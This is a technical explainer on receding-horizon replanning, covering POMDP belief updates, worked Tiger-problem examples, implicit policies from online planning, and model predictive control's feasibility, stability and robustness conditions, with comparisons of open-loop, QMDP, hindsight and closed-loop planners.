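# Receding-horizon replanning in place of a complete contingent plan

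## Contingent plans, policies and choosing only the next action

Receding-horizon replanning is a method of choosing actions one at a time under uncertainty. A program that uses it searches a limited number of steps ahead, carries out only the first action of the best course it finds, reads its sensors, and searches again from the new situation. Control engineers use one form of it called model predictive control. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics usually call the method online planning.

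The alternative to replanning is to write a complete contingent plan before acting, which specifies what to do in every situation that could arise. An inspector can look up any sequence of events in the plan and find the corresponding action. A system that replans has no such plan, and describing exactly what it has instead requires some vocabulary.

### The model and its terms

The usual mathematical model for these problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An *agent*, the decision-maker, acts in a world that is always in some *state*, which describes everything relevant to the decision. When the agent takes an *action*, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action (the "Markov" property). The agent also receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the action was in the old state. The agent never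 sees the state itself. After each action it receives an *observation*, such as a camera image, which gives information about the new state but may be wrong or ambiguous.

The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward. A reward t steps away is usually multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of its full value. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, also interpret this discounted sum as the expected undiscounted total when the task has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. The *horizon* is the number of future steps a planner considers when it chooses the next action, though the task itself may run much longer or forever.

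A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most actions do some of both. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, give the example of a driverless car at a crossing without traffic lights. Slowing down delays the car at first, but it may be the best action because the car then learns what the pedestrians and other drivers intend and can get across sooner.

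An agent that cannot see the state needs some memory of what has happened. It could store every past action and observation, but that list grows without end. The standard solution is a *belief*: a probability for each possible state, given everything the agent has done and observed. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, notes that a correctly computed belief loses nothing that matters, because an agent with the full history could do no better. After each step the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule. If b is the old belief, a the action and o the observation, the new probability of a state s′ is

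$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator scales the results so that they add up to 1.

### The Tiger problem

In a toy example the field has used for decades, an agent stands before two closed doors. One door hides a tiger and the other a treasure, and at the start each arrangement is equally likely. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. The reward is 10 for opening the treasure door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. When the agent listens, it hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door. A variant adds a waiting action with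 a reward of 0.

Suppose the agent listens and hears a growl on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the agent can update its belief with a single application of Bayes' rule. The probability that the tiger is on the left becomes 0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5), which is 0.85. After a second growl on the left, it is 0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15), or about 0.97. If the second growl had come from the right instead, it would have cancelled the first and returned the belief to 0.5. The belief depends only on how many more growls have come from one side than from the other.

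| Lead of left growls over right | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward of opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

The last column is the sum of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. At a belief of 0.85, for instance, it is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100. An agent that is 85% sure should still accept the penalty for listening again, because the penalty for meeting the tiger is ten times the reward for finding the treasure. When only one action is left, opening a door is better than listening only if the agent is more than 90% sure.

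Kaelbling and colleagues found that in the endless, discounted game, an agent that starts out knowing nothing does best to listen until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, and then open the door on the side with fewer growls. With the numbers above, this agent averages about 2.7 listens and a gain of about 4 points per door opened.

### How the written plan grows

A *contingent plan* is a tree that gives an action for every sequence of observations up to some depth. The top node holds the first action. From each node above the last level, one branch for each possible observation leads to a node with the next action. To carry out the plan, the agent follows the branch that matches what it observes and needs no probabilities.

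With two possible observations at each step, a tree 10 steps deep has 1,023 decision points and one 20 steps deep has over a million. The tree grows even faster with real sensors, which can return far more than two different readings.

Finding the best tree is harder than storing it, because every decision point could hold any of the available actions. The Tiger problem has 27 different two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans. Many of these are not the best choice at any belief, and Kaelbling and colleagues need only five of the 27 two-step plans. Exact methods rely on discarding useless trees early, yet Lauri and colleagues still recommend these methods only for problems with up to a few dozen states. The problem itself is hard. Finding an optimal plan for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer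 can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the problem. For tasks that never end, no algorithm can solve every case.

A *policy* is any rule that gives an action for every belief or history. A contingent plan is one way to write down a policy for a limited number of steps. Its tree is large because it lists behaviour case by case. Some problems allow a much shorter description, such as the one-sentence Tiger rule, but the designer of a large system usually has no assurance that one exists and no practical way to find it.

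### Planning for the present belief only

The agent will never visit most of the tree. If the first growl comes from the left, it no longer needs the branch for a first growl on the right. *Markovian Decision Processes with Probabilistic Observation of States* (Satia and Lave, 1973) presents an early method that exploits this, a search that maximises expected discounted reward from a given starting point only. The search keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the value of each belief at the edge of its tree. To focus on likely futures whose values are still uncertain, it extends the tree from the belief with the largest product of three quantities: the discount at that depth, the probability of the observations that lead there, and the gap between the two estimates.

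Several other researchers took up the idea in the late 1990s, some using random sampling instead of exhaustive search. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2008) surveyed these methods and compared them with the older approach, offline planning. Offline planning finds an action for every possible belief before the agent starts, so the agent only has to look up its action at run time. Online planning alternates with acting and finds an action only for the agent's current belief. Offline methods give an action instantly at run time, but when the survey was written, planning for a large problem often took more than an hour, and a small change in the environment could mean hours or days of recomputation. Online methods adapt at once to a new model or goal, but they have to plan between actions, sometimes within a fraction of a second. The distinction is still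 standard. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024), for example, describes offline planning as producing a global policy and online planning as producing a local one.

Ross and colleagues give a general form of the online loop, which most later planners share:

1. Search ahead from the current belief through possible actions and observations, and estimate the value of each available action.
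2. Execute the action with the highest estimate.
3. Receive an observation.
4. Update the belief by Bayes' rule.
5. Discard the parts of the search that belong to actions not taken and observations not made, and return to step 1.

In one possible run of the Tiger problem, the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is behind the left door. The search favours listening, and the agent hears a growl on the left, which raises the belief to 0.85. A new search again favours listening, and another growl from the left raises the belief to 0.97. A third search, if it looks far enough ahead, favours opening the right door. The agent has made three decisions without anyone specifying what it would have done if the second growl had come from the right.

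Such a system still makes a short contingent plan on each pass through the loop. The tree it searches has a branch for every action and, below each action, a branch for every observation. *DESPOT* (2016), which introduced a planner of this kind, points out that keeping one action at each belief in that tree and deleting the others leaves a policy tree. This policy tree is the contingent plan, rooted in the present belief. The agent uses its top node and discards the rest.

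Online planning still faces exponential growth. The Tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so its full search tree grows sixfold at every level and has more than 60 million branches at depth ten. Online planning reduces computation by stopping the search early and ignoring beliefs that the agent cannot reach from its current one. The planner replaces the tree below the cut-off with an estimate, for example the average result of simulated runs under a simple default policy. Errors in that estimate matter less the deeper the search goes. Ross and colleagues favour using a rough offline solution to supply the estimates and online search to refine them.

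### The policy that nobody wrote

The loop defines a policy without writing one down. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every belief, and the planner produces an action for any belief it starts from. The actions it would choose across all beliefs form its *implicit policy*, although nobody has computed that policy as a whole.

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, write that a planning algorithm used online is "itself simply a policy", one that does a good deal of computing at each state. Their argument concerns fully visible states, but it also applies to a POMDP, which is equivalent to a fully visible process whose states are beliefs. Writing out a general policy takes space proportional to the number of states, while their planner's running time per decision does not depend on that number,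 so they describe the algorithm as a compact representation of a near-optimal policy. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) uses "implicit policies" in the same sense, for a tree search that executes one action and replans at every step.

Many planners draw random samples because they cannot examine every future. The same belief can then produce different actions on different runs, so the implicit policy fixes only a probability for each action. Suppose a Tiger agent has one action left and a belief of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left. It estimates the value of opening the right door by drawing nine states at random from its belief and averaging the rewards. About 76% of the time, all nine states have the tiger on the left, so the estimate is +10 and the agent opens the door. Otherwise, the estimate is at most −2.2, which is worse than the −1 for listening,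 so the agent listens. The implicit policy at that belief is therefore to open the door with probability 0.76 and otherwise listen, although opening is the better choice.

An implicit policy can also differ from every plan that the searches find along the way. Suppose a Tiger planner always looks exactly two steps ahead, with no discounting, and has heard two more growls from the left than from the right. Opening the right-hand door now earns 6.7 on average and leaves one step for a listen at −1, for a total of 5.7. Listening now, and opening only if the next growl agrees, earns about 6.6. The search therefore returns the plan "listen, then probably open", and the agent listens. If it hears another growl on the left, opening at once and opening after one more listen have exactly equal value. Kaelbling and colleagues, in their analysis of the two-step problem, have the agent listen first at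 every belief. A loop that settles ties in the same way listens for ever, losing 1 per step and always planning to open a door on the next step. A discount factor slightly below 1 breaks the tie in favour of opening, so the loop opens a door at a lead of three growls, whereas the best policy for the endless game does so at a lead of two.

The belief alone determines the planner's choice, or the probability of each action, only if each search starts from scratch. *Online Belief State Planning*, a textbook chapter, describes tree searches that keep the part of the old tree below the observation actually received. Such a planner can choose differently at the same belief, depending on how much earlier search it reuses. A time limit in milliseconds can also change the choice, because a busy computer gets through less of the search in that time.

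In games with hidden cards or moves, a search agrees with a single policy only if it is deliberately designed to. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) treats search in these games as "re-solving". The program works out its strategy afresh at each position, but in a way that matches one original solution, even though no explicit copy of that solution exists.

### Plan, policy, procedure and record

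In ordinary speech, "plan" covers several things that become distinct once a system replans. Technical writing is not much stricter. Kaelbling and colleagues, for example, use the word for any mapping from situations to actions.

| Term | What it is | In the Tiger problem |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent plan | A tree with an action for every sequence of observations up to some depth | "Listen; after a growl on the left, listen again; after a growl on the right, listen again; ..." |
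| Policy | Any rule that gives an action, or a probability of each action, for every belief or history | "Listen until one side leads by two growls, then open the other door" |
| Planning procedure | The model, belief update, objective, search method, time budget and fallback that together produce each action | The odds and rewards above, Bayes' rule, a search of a given depth, and an action to take if time runs out |
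| Record | The actions and observations of one run | "Listen, growl left, listen, growl left, open right" |

The record that most systems leave behind traces only one path through the tree, though it is easily mistaken for a plan. A ten-step run of the Tiger problem passes through ten of the 1,023 decision points. The record also does not identify the policy that produced it. The record in the table fits both an agent that waits for a lead of two growls and an agent that always listens exactly twice and then opens a door, even when the growls disagree and opening is worth −45. The two agents act differently only when the first two growls disagree, which did not happen in this run.

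Procedures and policies also don't correspond one to one. A deep search and the one-sentence Tiger rule can choose the same action at every belief the agent reaches, though they share no code. One program can also define several policies. With a horizon of two steps, the Tiger planner described above waits for a third growl or never opens a door, but with a long enough horizon the same code opens a door at a lead of two.

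## Model predictive control and the receding horizon

Model predictive control (MPC) is the form of receding-horizon replanning that engineers use to run physical equipment, from refinery columns to aircraft. Its basic form is simpler than planning in a POMDP, because the controller knows the state and has a model that predicts the next state exactly. The difficulty comes from constraints, such as how far a valve can open or how much pressure a vessel can withstand. In the Tiger problem, a planner with too short a horizon loses reward. Under hard constraints, such a planner can also steer the system into a state where every available action breaks a limit.

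### One cycle of the controller

Control engineers call an action an *input* and the equipment the *plant*. The controller repeats four steps at regular intervals:

1. Measure the state, or estimate it from sensor readings.
2. Find the sequence of N inputs that has the lowest predicted cost and respects every constraint.
3. Apply the first input of that sequence.
4. Move the window of N steps forward by one step and solve the problem again from the new state.

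Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, set out the problem in step 2 in a form equivalent to this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u(0),\dots,u(N-1)}\quad & \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell\big(x(k),u(k)\big) + V_f\big(x(N)\big)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x(0)=x\\
& x(k+1)=f\big(x(k),u(k)\big)\\
& \big(x(k),u(k)\big)\in Z \quad \text{for } k=0,\dots,N-1\\
& x(N)\in X_f
\end{aligned}
$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
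|---|---|
| x | The state now |
| N | The horizon, in steps |
| u(k), x(k) | The planned input at step k, and the state that the model predicts at step k |
| f | The model, which gives the next state from a state and an input |
| ℓ | The stage cost of a single step, often a weighted sum of the squared distance from the target and the squared input |
| V_f | The terminal cost, a charge on the last predicted state that stands in for all costs after the window |
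| Z | The combinations of state and input that respect the limits |
| X_f | The terminal set, the states in which the prediction may end |

By convention, the target state is zero. The solution is an open-loop plan, a fixed sequence of inputs that does not depend on later observations. If the state is known and the model is exact, later observations add no information, so a fixed sequence performs as well as a contingent plan.

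Rawlings and colleagues write κ_N(x) for the first input of the best sequence from state x. This function is the controller's implicit policy. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, would produce the whole function, but with constraints or a nonlinear model this is usually intractable unless the state has few dimensions. MPC instead computes κ_N only at the states the plant visits. A later section covers the cases where engineers do compute the whole function in advance.

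An optimal controller for a task of exactly N steps would use κ_N at the first step, κ_{N−1} at the second, and so on, but an MPC controller uses κ_N at every step, as if N steps always remained. The plant therefore generally departs from the planned path, as does the Tiger agent that never opens a door.

The time for one solution depends mainly on the model. With a linear model and a quadratic cost, step 2 becomes a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly and reliably. Cannon (2023), in *C21 Model Predictive Control*, gives about 2 milliseconds for a problem with 10 variables and 100 constraints on an ordinary computer. He gives about 10 seconds for a nonlinear problem with the same number of variables, balancing an inverted pendulum. A solver for such nonlinear problems may also stop at a suboptimal plan.

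### Refineries, then robots

The idea predates its industrial use. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) mentions a moving-horizon controller that Propoi described in 1963. It also quotes a 1967 textbook in which Lee and Markus proposed measuring the state, computing a plan very rapidly, using its first portion and then starting again.

Industry put the idea into practice in the 1970s. Engineers at Shell Oil first applied their own version in 1973, and Cutler and Ramaker presented it in 1979 as dynamic matrix control. Richalet and colleagues published the first description of working applications in 1976. They had controlled a column in a catalytic cracking unit, a steam generator and a PVC plant, and reported benefits of $150,000 a year from the cracking unit's column and $220,000 a year from two columns in the PVC plant.

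The savings came from operating near the constraints. A process unit often earns most when it runs at several of its limits, and steadier control lets operators move its settings closer to those limits without crossing them. The optimal control theory of the 1960s offered strong stability results with an infinite horizon, but it generally left out constraints, which Qin and Badgwell list among the reasons it had little effect on the process industries.

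Vendors told Qin and Badgwell of more than 4,600 applications through 1999, over twice as many as in a survey five years earlier. Of those whose type was known, 67% were in refining. The count was imprecise, since each vendor decided what counted as one application, and it left out systems that companies such as Eastman Chemical had developed for themselves. A controller with a single variable could count as much as one at an olefins plant with 603 outputs and 283 inputs.

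More recent accounts describe the spread of MPC but give no figures. Cannon calls it arguably the most widespread advanced control method in industry, and notes that faster computers and better algorithms have extended it to systems that need new inputs at short intervals. Badgwell and Qin, in *Model-Predictive Control in Practice*, a later reference entry, still name refining and chemicals as the areas where it is most widely accepted. Sun, Sood and colleagues (2016), in *No-Regret Replanning under Uncertainty*, describe a closely related method in which flying and ground robots simulate a library of ready-made manoeuvres, discard those that would cause a collision, follow part of the best remaining one and then choose again.

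### Valid plans that lead to a dead end

One example is a system whose state is a single number x, with x_next = 2x + u. Without control, the state doubles at every step. The input u must lie between −1 and 1, and the state must stay within 5 of zero. The penalty for each step is u², so only control effort counts.

A planner with a horizon of one step starts at x = 0.9. The input u = 0 requires no control effort and leads to 1.8, well inside the limit. The planner picks u = 0 again and reaches 3.6. From there, the state would double to 7.2 with no input, and even the strongest opposing input, u = −1, would only reduce that to 6.2, which is still over the limit. The problem therefore has no solution, although both earlier plans met every constraint.

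The planner reaches the dead end at 3.6, but breaking the limits was already unavoidable at 1.8. From any state x above 1, the strongest opposing input leads to 2x − 1, so the excess over 1 doubles at every step, because (2x − 1) − 1 = 2(x − 1). The best possible path from 1.8 therefore runs through 2.6 and 4.2 to 7.4. At 1, the input −1 holds the state in place. A controller can respect the limits forever only from states in the range −1 to 1, inclusive.

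A set is *control invariant* if, from every state in it, some permitted input keeps the next state in the set. In this example, the interval from −1 to 1 is the largest control invariant set within the limits, and replanning cannot bring the state back once it has left that interval.

Sun and colleagues describe a similar trap with three states. From the start, one action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a state that gives no reward. The agent cannot leave either state. An agent that does not yet know the rewards can choose wrongly and lose 1 at every step from then on. They conclude that no learning planner can be guaranteed to match the best path without further assumptions about which states it can reach or whether it can reset. Their guarantee compares each choice with the best choice at the state the agent has reached. By that measure, an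 agent stuck in the zero-reward state makes no further mistakes, so the guarantee does not rule out the trap.

A longer horizon can prevent the failure in the scalar example. The table shows the results from x = 0.9 with horizons of one to four steps. The only condition on the final predicted state is still the limit of 5.

| Horizon | States visited | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 1.8, 3.6 | No solution at 3.6 |
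| 2 | 0.9, 1.8, 2.72 | No solution at 2.72 |
| 3 | 0.9, 1.38, 1.76 | No solution at 1.76 |
| 4 | 0.9, 0.915, 0.923, ... | Settles near 0.93 |

With a horizon of four, every plan lets the state drift up to 5 at the end of the window, because that saves effort. The controller never reaches that point because it applies only the first input and then plans again. It therefore stays safe indefinitely, even though each plan, if followed to the end, would lead to failure one step later. A horizon of three looks almost the same but fails, so the designer needs some analysis to determine how long the horizon must be.

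In *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) add the weighted cost of additional predicted steps to the objective and identify regions of states from which the controller always finds a solution and the state converges to the target. A larger weight enlarges the region. With enough weight, it includes any state that the controller can bring close to the target within its horizon.

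### A condition on the last predicted state

The more established remedy is to restrict where the prediction may end. If the last predicted state in the scalar example must lie between −1 and 1, the one-step planner at 0.9 can no longer choose u = 0. The optimal input under the new condition is −0.8, which leads to exactly 1. From there the only acceptable input is −1, which keeps the state at 1.

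The planner now always has a solution. If the state x is between −1 and 1, then u = −x is a permitted input and gives 2x − x = x, so the state can at least stay where it is. This property is called *recursive feasibility*, which means that if the problem is solvable at one step, it is solvable at every later step.

Recursive feasibility does not guarantee that the state converges to zero. If the one-step planner minimizes only effort, it lets the state double until the next doubling would take it outside the set. From 0.1 the state goes to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1, where the planner applies the maximum effort at every step from then on. Every start other than zero ends at 1 or −1, as far from the target as the terminal condition allows, even though the controller satisfies all its constraints.

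### Conditions that guarantee convergence

Scokaert, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), in *Constrained model predictive control*, are the standard reference for the theory of stability in MPC. Rawlings and colleagues state the main result for a continuous model, continuous costs and bounded inputs. It rests on these conditions:

- From every state in the terminal set X_f, some permitted input keeps the next state in X_f and lowers the terminal cost by at least the stage cost of that step: V_f(f(x,u)) ≤ V_f(x) − ℓ(x,u).
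- The stage cost is zero at the target and grows at least as fast as some increasing, unbounded function of the distance from it.
- The terminal cost shrinks to zero as the state approaches the target, and X_f has the target in its interior. If X_f is only a single point, a separate assumption has to ensure that reaching it from nearby states is cheap.

If the first problem has a solution, then so does every later one, and the state converges to the target. Small initial deviations also stay small. Control theorists call convergence with this property *asymptotic stability*.

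The scalar example with effort alone violates the second condition, since u² can be zero at any distance from the target. Changing the stage cost to x² + u² fixes this, but the terminal set from −1 to 1 then violates the first condition, because at x = 1 the only input that keeps the state in the set leaves it at 1, so the terminal cost does not fall. A smaller terminal set, from −0.5 to 0.5, works. From any state in it, the input u = −2x is within the limits and takes the state to zero in one step, at a cost of x² + 4x². Setting V_f(x) = 5x² therefore satisfies the first condition with equality.

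The proof reuses the old plan to show that the new problem has a solution. From x = 0.9, a horizon of three steps is the shortest that can reach the new terminal set. The best plan applies −1 three times, with predicted states 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 and a total cost of 5.01. The controller applies the first input, and the state moves to 0.8. The two unused inputs then lead to 0.6 and 0.2, and appending −2 × 0.2 = −0.4 leads to zero, which completes a valid plan for the new problem.

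The same plan settles the question of convergence. It costs 3.20, which is the old total of 5.01 minus the 1.81 for the step just taken. The solver can only match or improve on it, and here it finds a plan that costs 3.17. In general, with V_N⁰(x) for the lowest cost from x,

$$V_N^0\big(f(x,\kappa_N(x))\big) \le V_N^0(x) - \ell\big(x,\kappa_N(x)\big)$$

The optimal cost falls at every step by at least the stage cost just incurred. It can never go below zero, so the stage costs must shrink to zero, and the second condition means the state must too. In the example, the state goes from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.23, 0.09 and 0.03. A function that falls in this way along every path of a system is a *Lyapunov function*. Rawlings and colleagues compare it with the energy of a mechanical system that friction gradually brings to rest.

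*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They also let the designer choose the terminal set, which affects where the controller can start. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), a tutorial, notes that the smallest possible terminal set is the target alone, but that a smaller set allows fewer starting states. In the scalar example with a one-step horizon, the controller can start up to 0.5 from zero if the prediction must end at zero, and up to 0.75 if it may end anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. Lengthening the horizon moves both limits towards 1 but makes the problem to be solved at each step larger.

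The implicit policy can be discontinuous even when the controller always converges. Rawlings and colleagues give an example, from work by Meadows and others in 1995, in which an input u moves one coordinate of the state by u and the other by u³. With a three-step horizon and a requirement to end at zero, the controller always brings the state to the target, but its policy has jumps. Two almost identical states can lead to quite different inputs, so an engineer cannot assume that a test at one state predicts how the controller will act at a nearby one.

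### When the solver stops early or finds nothing

The proof assumes that the solver finds the best plan every time. Feasibility doesn't require this, because the shifted plan is available before the solver starts. Cannon suggests timing the controller so that it can use the next part of the previous plan if necessary, and notes that this allows a guarantee of stability. Predictive safety filters, described in a later section, use the same kind of backup plan for another purpose.

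The commercial products in Qin and Badgwell's survey took more pragmatic approaches. One, for very fast processes, solved the problem without constraints and then set any input that exceeded its limit to that limit. The resulting loss in performance was hard to predict. Most products treated limits on the plant's outputs as soft, with a penalty for crossing them, because a large disturbance can make hard limits impossible to meet. Two products let engineers rank hard output limits by priority and dropped the least important ones when no solution existed. Another turned itself off if its plan ended too far from the intended steady state.

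These fallbacks are part of the planning procedure. Two controllers with the same model, objective and horizon behave differently in an emergency if one drops its least important limit and the other returns control of the plant to the operators.

### Disturbances and tubes

The stability result assumes that the next state is exactly the one the model predicted. Real plants have disturbances, imperfect models and errors in the estimated state, and Rawlings and colleagues warn that any of these can destroy both recursive feasibility and stability. For example, the one-step controller holds the scalar system at 1, but if a disturbance pushes the state to 1.1, even the strongest opposing input leads to 1.2, so no allowed input satisfies the terminal condition.

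Suppose that a disturbance w of up to 0.1 in either direction enters at every step, so that x_next = 2x + u + w. Requiring a fixed input sequence to respect the limits under every possible series of disturbances is far too cautious here. Under a fixed sequence, the possible deviation from the predicted state doubles at each step and grows by another 0.1, so it is 0.1 after one step, 0.3 after two and 6.3 after six. No fixed six-step sequence can therefore guarantee that the state stays within 5 of zero, but a controller that reacts to what it measures can easily do so from most states between −1 and 1.

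*Robust* MPC builds that reaction into the prediction. In the tube version, the controller plans a path for an imaginary plant without disturbances. A simple feedback rule then pulls the real plant towards the planned path. If z is the planned state and v the planned input, the controller can apply

$$u = v - 2(x - z)$$

In the scalar example, this rule cancels the existing deviation at each step and leaves only the newest disturbance. The real state therefore stays within 0.1 of the planned one. This band around the planned path is the *tube*.

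The correction can use up to 0.2 of the input range, so the planner has to keep v between −0.8 and 0.8. It also keeps the planned state within 4.9 of zero to leave room for the deviation. The planning problem again has an exact model, so the argument with the shifted plan applies unchanged. The terminal set still provides recursive feasibility, and the terminal cost still provides the steady decrease that stability requires, as *Tube-based Robust Model Predictive Control for a Distributed Parameter System* (2020) sets out.

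With the narrower input range, the planned state has to stay within 0.8 of zero, so the real state can be up to 0.9 from zero. In this example, the tube does not reduce the range of states the controller can handle. Above 0.9, no controller can withstand a run of bad disturbances, because even the strongest input leads to 2x − 1 + 0.1, which is larger than x. The guarantee is still weaker than before, because the planned state converges to zero but the real state only comes within 0.1 of zero and keeps fluctuating there.

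The designer must also know a bound on the disturbance, and the guarantee fails if a disturbance exceeds that bound. Choosing a larger bound to be cautious shrinks the range of states from which any controller can guarantee safety. With disturbances of up to 0.5, that range extends only 0.5 on either side of zero.

The feedback rule in this example is fixed in advance. In principle, a controller could also optimise the rules, choosing for each future step a function from the measured state to an input. Mayne (2015), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, notes that optimising over arbitrary functions is too complex, and that researchers therefore often restrict the search to functions with a few adjustable parameters. The result is a compact contingent plan, since its later inputs depend on states the controller has not yet measured.

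## Replanning after an observation and planning for an observation

A system that replans always responds to what it has observed, because each search starts from the updated belief or state estimate. Whether it ever acts in order to observe depends on how the search models later decisions. If the search fixes later actions in advance, an observation cannot change them and so has no value in the calculation. An observation also has no value if the search models the hidden state as soon becoming visible whatever the agent does. In both cases, the agent uses any observation it happens to receive but never acts in order to get one.

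### What the next decision may depend on

Suppose that a planner chooses an action a₀ now and an action a₁ one step later, with rewards r₀ and r₁. Between the two, the world moves to a state s₁ and the agent receives an observation o₁. Four common planning methods differ only in what they let a₁ depend on. Leaving out the discount factor, they assign these values to the present belief:

$$
\begin{aligned}
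\text{Open-loop:}\quad & \max_{a_0,\,a_1}\ \mathbb{E}[\,r_0 + r_1\,]\\
\text{Closed-loop:}\quad & \max_{a_0}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0 + \max_{a_1}\mathbb{E}[\,r_1 \mid o_1\,]\,\big]\\
\text{QMDP:}\quad & \max_{a_0}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0 + \max_{a_1}\mathbb{E}[\,r_1 \mid s_1\,]\,\big]\\
\text{Hindsight:}\quad & \max_{a_0}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0 + \max_{a_1} r_1\,\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

In *open-loop planning*, the agent chooses both actions now, so a₁ cannot depend on anything it learns between them. In *closed-loop planning*, a₁ can depend on the observation the agent will have made by then.

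*QMDP*, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling proposed in 1995, lets a₁ depend on the true state. Ross and colleagues describe it as assuming that all partial observability disappears after a single step. The planner solves the fully observable problem once to get a value for each action in each state, then averages those values over its belief.

*Hindsight optimisation* goes further and lets a₁ depend on how every chance event will turn out. The planner samples scenarios, each of which fixes the hidden state and all later chance outcomes, and finds the best plan for each one separately. It then averages the results for each first action.

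Extra information can only help a decision-maker, so each value in the list is at least as high as the one above it. *DESPOT* criticises hindsight optimisation for optimising an upper bound on the value of the problem instead of the value itself.

A fifth method, *certainty-equivalent planning*, replaces the belief with a single state, such as the most likely one, and plans as if that state were certain.

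All five methods can run in a receding-horizon loop. Those that need less computation are attractive because they are fast. With four actions, two observations and three steps, an open-loop planner has 64 action sequences to compare, while a closed-loop planner has 16,384 possible contingent plans.

### The Tiger problem with waiting

The agent can now wait, as well as open a door or listen. Waiting carries no penalty, gives no information and leaves the tiger where it is. The table shows what each method calculates when the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, with a three-step horizon and no discounting.

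| Method | Open a door | Listen | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent, assuming the tiger is on the left | 30 (right door) | 19 | 20 | Open the right door |
| Open-loop | −45 | −1 | 0 | Wait |
| QMDP | −25 | 19 | 20 | Wait |
| Hindsight optimisation | −25 | 19 | 20 | Wait |
| Closed-loop | −45 | 2.98 | 0 | Listen |

The certainty-equivalent planner has to break a tie between the two sides. Once it has picked one, it assigns no value to listening and predicts a treasure at every step. But it is opening a door at random, so it loses 45 on average, and it does the same each time the game restarts.

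An open-loop planner can open a door at any point in its sequence, but its choice of door cannot depend on the growls it hears before then. The door it opens therefore hides the tiger half the time, for an average of −45, and listening first only lowers the total. Waiting at every step gives 0, which is the best an open-loop plan can achieve at any horizon. The agent waits, learns nothing, and faces the same problem at the next step, so it waits forever. If someone told it that the tiger was 97% likely to be on the left, however, it would use that information and plan to open the right door.

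QMDP reaches the same decision for a different reason. It values each action as if, from the next step on, the agent will see the tiger and collect 10 per step. With N steps left, waiting is worth 10(N − 1), listening 10(N − 1) − 1, and opening a door 10(N − 1) − 45. Waiting is worth 1 more than listening at every horizon, with or without a discount factor, so the agent keeps waiting and never collects the reward it expects.

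Hindsight optimisation produces the same numbers, because within each scenario the planner knows where the tiger is now and where it will be after every restart. But if the planner samples only ten scenarios, about once in 500 searches all ten put the tiger on the same side, and the planner opens a door.

In *FF-Replan*, Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) suggest a version of hindsight optimisation that finds the best plan for each scenario and chooses the most common first action among those plans. That version does worse here because every one of those plans starts by opening the door with the treasure. Each door is therefore the first choice in about half the scenarios, and listening or waiting is the first choice in none.

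Closed-loop planning needs a long enough horizon. With two steps, the agent can listen only once before opening a door, and one observation doesn't make that worthwhile. Listening and then waiting would total −1, so the agent waits from the start.

With three steps, it can listen twice. The two growls agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and the agent then opens the door on the other side. Otherwise it waits. The plan's value is

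$$
-2 + 0.85^2 \times 10 - 0.15^2 \times 100 = -2 + 7.225 - 2.25 = 2.975
$$

Listening therefore has value only because the plan branches on what the agent hears. If the agent had to open the same door whatever it heard, the two growls would be worth nothing.

That value is for a task that ends after three steps. In a receding-horizon loop, the three-step planner always has more steps to come. With a slight discount to break ties, it listens until one side leads by three growls. This earns about 0.98 per step in the long run, compared with 1.08 for the agent that opens a door at a lead of two.

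### Why the standard problem hides the fault

Ross and colleagues write that information-gathering actions are always suboptimal according to QMDP's estimates. Yet in the standard Tiger problem, which has no wait action, QMDP listens and even follows the optimal policy. It listens because, with a reward of −1, listening loses the least reward while putting off opening a door until the next step, when QMDP assumes the tiger's location will be known. Hindsight optimisation with enough samples does the same. Both methods would therefore get a perfect score in a test on the standard problem, but adding a wait action with no penalty would reduce their reward to zero.

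Ross and colleagues also describe a refinement of QMDP, the fast informed bound, which takes some account of partial observability. It differs from QMDP only when an action can lead to several states, and both listening and waiting leave the tiger in place. Waiting therefore still scores exactly 1 higher than listening under the fast informed bound.

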